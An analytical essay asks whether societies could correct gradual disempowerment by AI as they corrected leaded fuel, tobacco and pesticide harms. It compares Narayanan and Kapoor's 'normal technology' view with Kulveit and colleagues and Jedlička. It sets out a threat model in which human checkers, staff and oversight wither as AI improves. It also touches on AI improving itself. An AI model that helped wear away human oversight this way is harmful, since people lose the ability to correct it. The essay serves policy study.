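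Industry has lost some fights over AI regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and by the end of the year California and New York had enacted safety laws for the largest developers. In December, President Trump responded by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has done less than the states. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules and audits.

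The state laws also deal mainly with catastrophic accidents and misuse, so a developer could fully comply with California's law while its customers replaced all their staff with AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposite sides in this dispute. Anthropic's position is closer to that of the large refiners of 1982, which had already paid for cleaner equipment and wanted their competitors to do the same, than to that of GM when it split with the makers of leaded gasoline. The GM case is a little like this one, but GM could abandon lead because it sold cars, whereas Anthropic sells AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that people building the most powerful systems have publicly called the pace too fast and said none of them can slow down alone. A rule that bound them all would solve that problem.

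Such a split could produce stricter rules on how companies build and test AI. It would do much less for people whose employers no longer need them, because every developer gains when customers use AI for more of their work. Reformers would probably find better allies outside the industry, such as licensed professions like medicine and law, and insurers, who fought the carmakers over air bags.

Governments can also pay opponents of reform. Under a 1972 law, the American government compensated manufacturers when it took their pesticides off the market, which made bans easier to impose. But a pesticide maker loses only one product, while AI developers hope to sell to almost every business in the world, and no government could afford to compensate them for losing that market.

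Competition between governments was also largely missing from the earlier cases. No country thought lead in its air gave it an advantage over its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect countries to race each other into careless use of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Their reasoning works for accidents, but a government that replaces officials with AI gets the savings immediately while its citizens lose influence, and that loss may not restrain the people making the decision.

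### What would play the part of unleaded fuel?

Unleaded gasoline let people keep driving. The equivalent for AI would be a way to get work done at a similar cost without giving up control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think many such methods exist. Organisations can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and give it access only to what each task requires. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make commercial sense. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo overtook Cruise, which had a weaker safety record and lost its licence.

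This commercial reason shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a bank pays $4 for a person to check each AI decision, a mistake costs the bank $1,000, and the checker catches every mistake. If the AI errs once in 100 decisions, checking saves $10 for every $4 spent. If it errs once in 1,000, checking saves only $1, and the bank loses money by keeping the checker. Reliable AI is good for the bank's customers, but it removes the bank's reason to keep people involved. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if a person must approve every action, that person will usually become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor will win.

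Lead ruined the platinum in catalytic converters, so the adoption of converters helped to remove lead from petrol. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be legal responsibility. If the law required a named person to answer for each refused loan or medical dose, companies would have a reason to employ people who understood those decisions. But this protection would be weaker than the chemical incompatibility between lead and platinum, because lobbyists can persuade a legislature to change a law.

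Rules about how organisations use AI also look easier to enforce than limits on the technology. For example, a government can inspect how a welfare office uses AI even if it can't stop people from copying the model. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI changes society only when people deploy it, which gives governments and organisations many chances to intervene.

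### Decades of delay

If the January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues counts as the first credible warning, a delay as long as smoking's would put the first effective measure in 2042. The median delay of 27 years would put it in 2052, and a delay as long as leaded gasoline's would put it in 2075.

Whether that is soon enough depends more on how quickly organisations adopt AI than on how quickly AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

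Those figures are more than two years old, and AI has improved greatly since. But the latest annual rise in American output per hour, 2.4 percent, is healthy but not yet transformative. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify drastic government action, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the technology itself is speeding up. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, quotes a prediction that Anthropic's Claude will find ways to get more from the same computing power "entirely by itself". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even an AI that improved its own design would have to wait for organisations, laws and habits to change.

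People who expect rapid adoption think a capable AI could remove some of those obstacles. An AI system might learn how a company works and solve the problems that prevent its use, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that current data fit either view. Productivity growth could be modest because adoption is slow, or because companies are still reorganising before a much larger rise.

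The evidence so far better supports slow adoption, but even then reform could still come late. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered a transformation within decades quite fast. If AI spreads over the 40 years following ChatGPT's release in 2022, a measure adopted in 2052 will come when three-quarters of that period has passed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that regulators might act too late if AI were adopted very quickly. As of 2025, they had seen no examples of this in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

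### When trial and error is safe

Morone and Woodhouse had both worked for Lindblom, who defended reform in small steps. They asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and were surprised by how much regulators had learned from mistakes. For example, beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that new pesticides were killing bees, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming.

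They argue that trial and error works well when the effects of a mistake are bearable and people get clear information about it fairly soon. They discuss irreversible damage as a separate obstacle. Trial and error is safe when both conditions hold and people can also undo their mistakes without losses they can't bear.

Spraying trees in blossom met all three conditions. The pesticide DDT met them less fully, since persuasive evidence of its harm took about 25 years to accumulate. Disempowerment could fail all three, because it might affect every country, give little warning and weaken the people who would have to reverse it. The book leaves out social effects such as unemployment caused by robots, so applying its test to AI goes beyond what the book covers.

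In such cases, Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the problem until trial and error becomes safe. In the 1970s, when scientists feared that genetically engineered bacteria would escape from laboratories, American authorities prohibited the riskiest experiments and required containment for others. Researchers then tested the worst cases, and the authorities relaxed the rules as the results came in. If feedback is slow, people can also try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with ways to enrich uranium.

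A government could similarly let AI decide welfare claims in a few districts, keep experienced staff in the others, and make the scheme expire unless legislators renewed it. The experienced staff are the hardest part to preserve. If an agency with 1,000 caseworkers loses 8 percent of them each year and hires no replacements, after five years it still has about 660 and could return to the old system without much trouble. After 20 years it has about 190, many of them close to retirement. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to start even before AI can do the work, because people will stop training for jobs they think AI will take.

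*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a more general dilemma, in which managing a risk requires both knowledge of it and the power to act, but the conditions that favour one tend to work against the other. In 2026 a government could still reverse most uses of AI, but hardly anyone knows which uses will reduce human influence. By the time somebody knows, the government may no longer have the caseworkers it would need to reverse them.

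Engineered bacteria were also an unusually easy case, because scientists could keep them in a laboratory. Morone and Woodhouse were much less confident about global warming, which involved central parts of people's way of life. AI increasingly resembles global warming in this respect.

### The people who corrected earlier harms

Unions, juries, voters, scientists, journalists and government agencies all helped to correct the earlier harms. AI would affect them in different ways.

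Unions have the most to lose, because employers who can replace workers with AI have less reason to negotiate. The West Virginia miners' strike of 1969 worked because the country needed coal and the owners needed miners. Jedlička replies that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers of 1811. That should help them win concessions early, while employers still need their skills.

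Juries and judges don't get their power from being useful to employers. AI could also help people sue by letting a small law firm search the kind of archive that Minnesota forced the tobacco companies to release. But companies would have the same tools and more money, and a plaintiff would still have to prove an injury.

People keep the right to vote whether or not they have jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, which would lessen the usual worry that it will manipulate voters. Even if they are right, a voter who trades a little influence for a convenient service may not see that as acting against their own interests.

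Scientists could gain the most from AI, which can analyse in an afternoon data that Doll and Hill's assistants took months to tabulate. But AI companies own the most capable models and much of the data on how people use them, so they could dominate research on AI's effects, as Ethyl dominated research on lead.

Reporters can also use AI to read leaked documents, though chatbots that summarise the news take readers away from the newspapers that paid for the reporting. Local papers were closing long before chatbots existed, so AI would be adding to an old problem.

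AI could make up for agencies' shortage of inspectors. American safety inspectors reach only a small share of workplaces each year, but software could check every workplace's injury records. Kapoor and Narayanan concede, however, that decades of accumulating procedures and vetoes have weakened the American government's ability to carry out policy. An agency's independence also depends on where its money comes from. Since the 1998 tobacco settlement, American states have lost revenue when people quit smoking. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would likewise lose revenue whenever it restricted them.

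AI therefore most directly threatens power that comes from being needed, such as the power to strike. Votes and court verdicts depend on rules, and in the short run AI may make it easier for people to use votes and courts well. It is uncertain whether governments would keep obeying those rules if they no longer needed the people who benefit from them.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already need their people less than others do. A *rentier state*, as political scientists call it, gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. It can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends the money, and it can afford both generous benefits and a large police force.

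Suppose workers' taxes supply 80 percent of one government's revenue and 10 percent of another's. If a tenth of the workers in each country go on strike and stop paying taxes, the first government loses 8 percent of its revenue and the second loses 1 percent, so the second can wait much longer before giving in.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that weak or authoritarian governments may simply rely more on oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general sign that oil had made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

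Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it helps destroy established democracies, which is mildly reassuring for countries that are already democratic. Norway is the usual example of a democracy that has stayed strong with oil. Venezuela is a warning, since it was an oil-rich democracy for about four decades before its decline.

Alaska's experience suggests how far citizens could rely on payments from the state. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because of a budget gap, and the state supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. But Alaskans could still vote, the governor soon left office, and the state kept paying the dividend.

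AI differs from oil in ways that could leave people with either less power or more. Oil states still need soldiers, engineers and cleaners, though some Gulf states hire most of their workers from abroad and give them no vote. AI could reduce even the need for those workers. But oil producers can sell to foreigners and so don't have to rely on their own citizens as customers, while the world's AI companies as a group need customers somewhere. Household spending makes up nearly 70 percent of the American economy, so people would keep some power as consumers for as long as they had money to spend.

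### Would people resist?

Jedlička thinks people will react to AI before it disempowers them. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it, as a flood forecast can lead a town to build a wall.

His argument also eases the problem of proving that AI is responsible. He points out that whether AI caused a layoff may matter less politically than whom the public blames. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom also often try to get it back, a response psychologists call *reactance*. Voters therefore might not wait for an equivalent of the Surgeon General's report.

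He also does not expect the same result everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that would be global and permanent, but the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. If some countries kept people in charge, researchers could compare them with the rest, and people elsewhere could see that an alternative worked.

These are good reasons to give disempowerment a lower probability than simple extrapolation suggests. But Jedlička identifies ways resistance could arise without measuring how strong it would be, and some could instead weaken it. People who become attached to AI companions may defend the companies that make them, and a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He himself warns against survivorship bias and sees no assurance that societies would be as fortunate with an AI more intelligent than people.

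Jedlička admits that unrest may break out only after a long period of gradual disempowerment, by which time AI might be doing much of the work of the police and the army.

### Human control, but by which humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain with "people and organizations". That could be true even if most people lost their influence. If three directors run a company with 10,000 AI agents and no other staff, humans still control it, but it no longer has employees who could strike, leak a memo or refuse an order.

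Their list of serious risks includes concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and the decline of the free press, all of which would damage a society's ability to correct its problems. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether the damage could become permanent. They limit their forecast to a world with advanced AI but not superintelligence, and say they do not know what comes after that.

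In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI may be very different from "normal" technology. The difference would matter most if AI eventually replaced people in most kinds of work, because slow adoption would then only delay disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't happen because people will move to tasks not yet automated, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could learn the new jobs as well.

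Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger argument is that a government trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading might have to license models and control what researchers publish, which would give it a great deal of power over its citizens. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, much as Wildavsky recommended. This is sensible for cyberattacks, where a hospital can restore its files from a backup. To recover from disempowerment, a society would need to have kept trained people, independent institutions and the legal right to take decisions back from AI.

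### The features compared

| Feature of the earlier corrections | In AI-driven disempowerment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Shared | Researchers have described the risk before most of the possible harm |
| Concentrated opposition | Shared | Rich developers and investors already spend heavily on elections |
| Enough time to respond | Partly shared | Adoption may take decades, but so did many corrections |
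| Measurable outcome | Partly shared | Agencies could sample decisions, but nobody has agreed on a measure of influence |
| Identifiable victims | Partly shared | Displaced workers and bereaved parents can speak up, but mostly about other harms |
| Provable cause | Unknown | Many things reduce people's influence, and a worldwide change leaves few comparisons |
| Affordable substitute | Partly shared | Organisations can keep people in control, but this becomes relatively expensive as AI improves |
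| Enforceable rule | Partly shared | Governments can inspect organisations that use AI more easily than they can stop copying |
| Opponents whom reformers can divide or pay | Partly shared | Developers disagree about safety rules, but all gain when AI does more of the work |
| Little rivalry between states | Absent | Governments fear that limits would help their competitors |
| Prompt, clear feedback | Absent | Incomes and services may improve while influence falls. Dust disease and lead lacked this feature too |
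| Limited errors | Unknown | Early mistakes may be local, but competition could spread them to every country |
| A source of harm that people can remove | Unknown | Reversal depends on keeping skilled staff and the power to overrule AI |
| Correctors that the harm leaves intact | Partly shared | AI may help scientists and courts, but it weakens strikes and could make governments less dependent on citizens |
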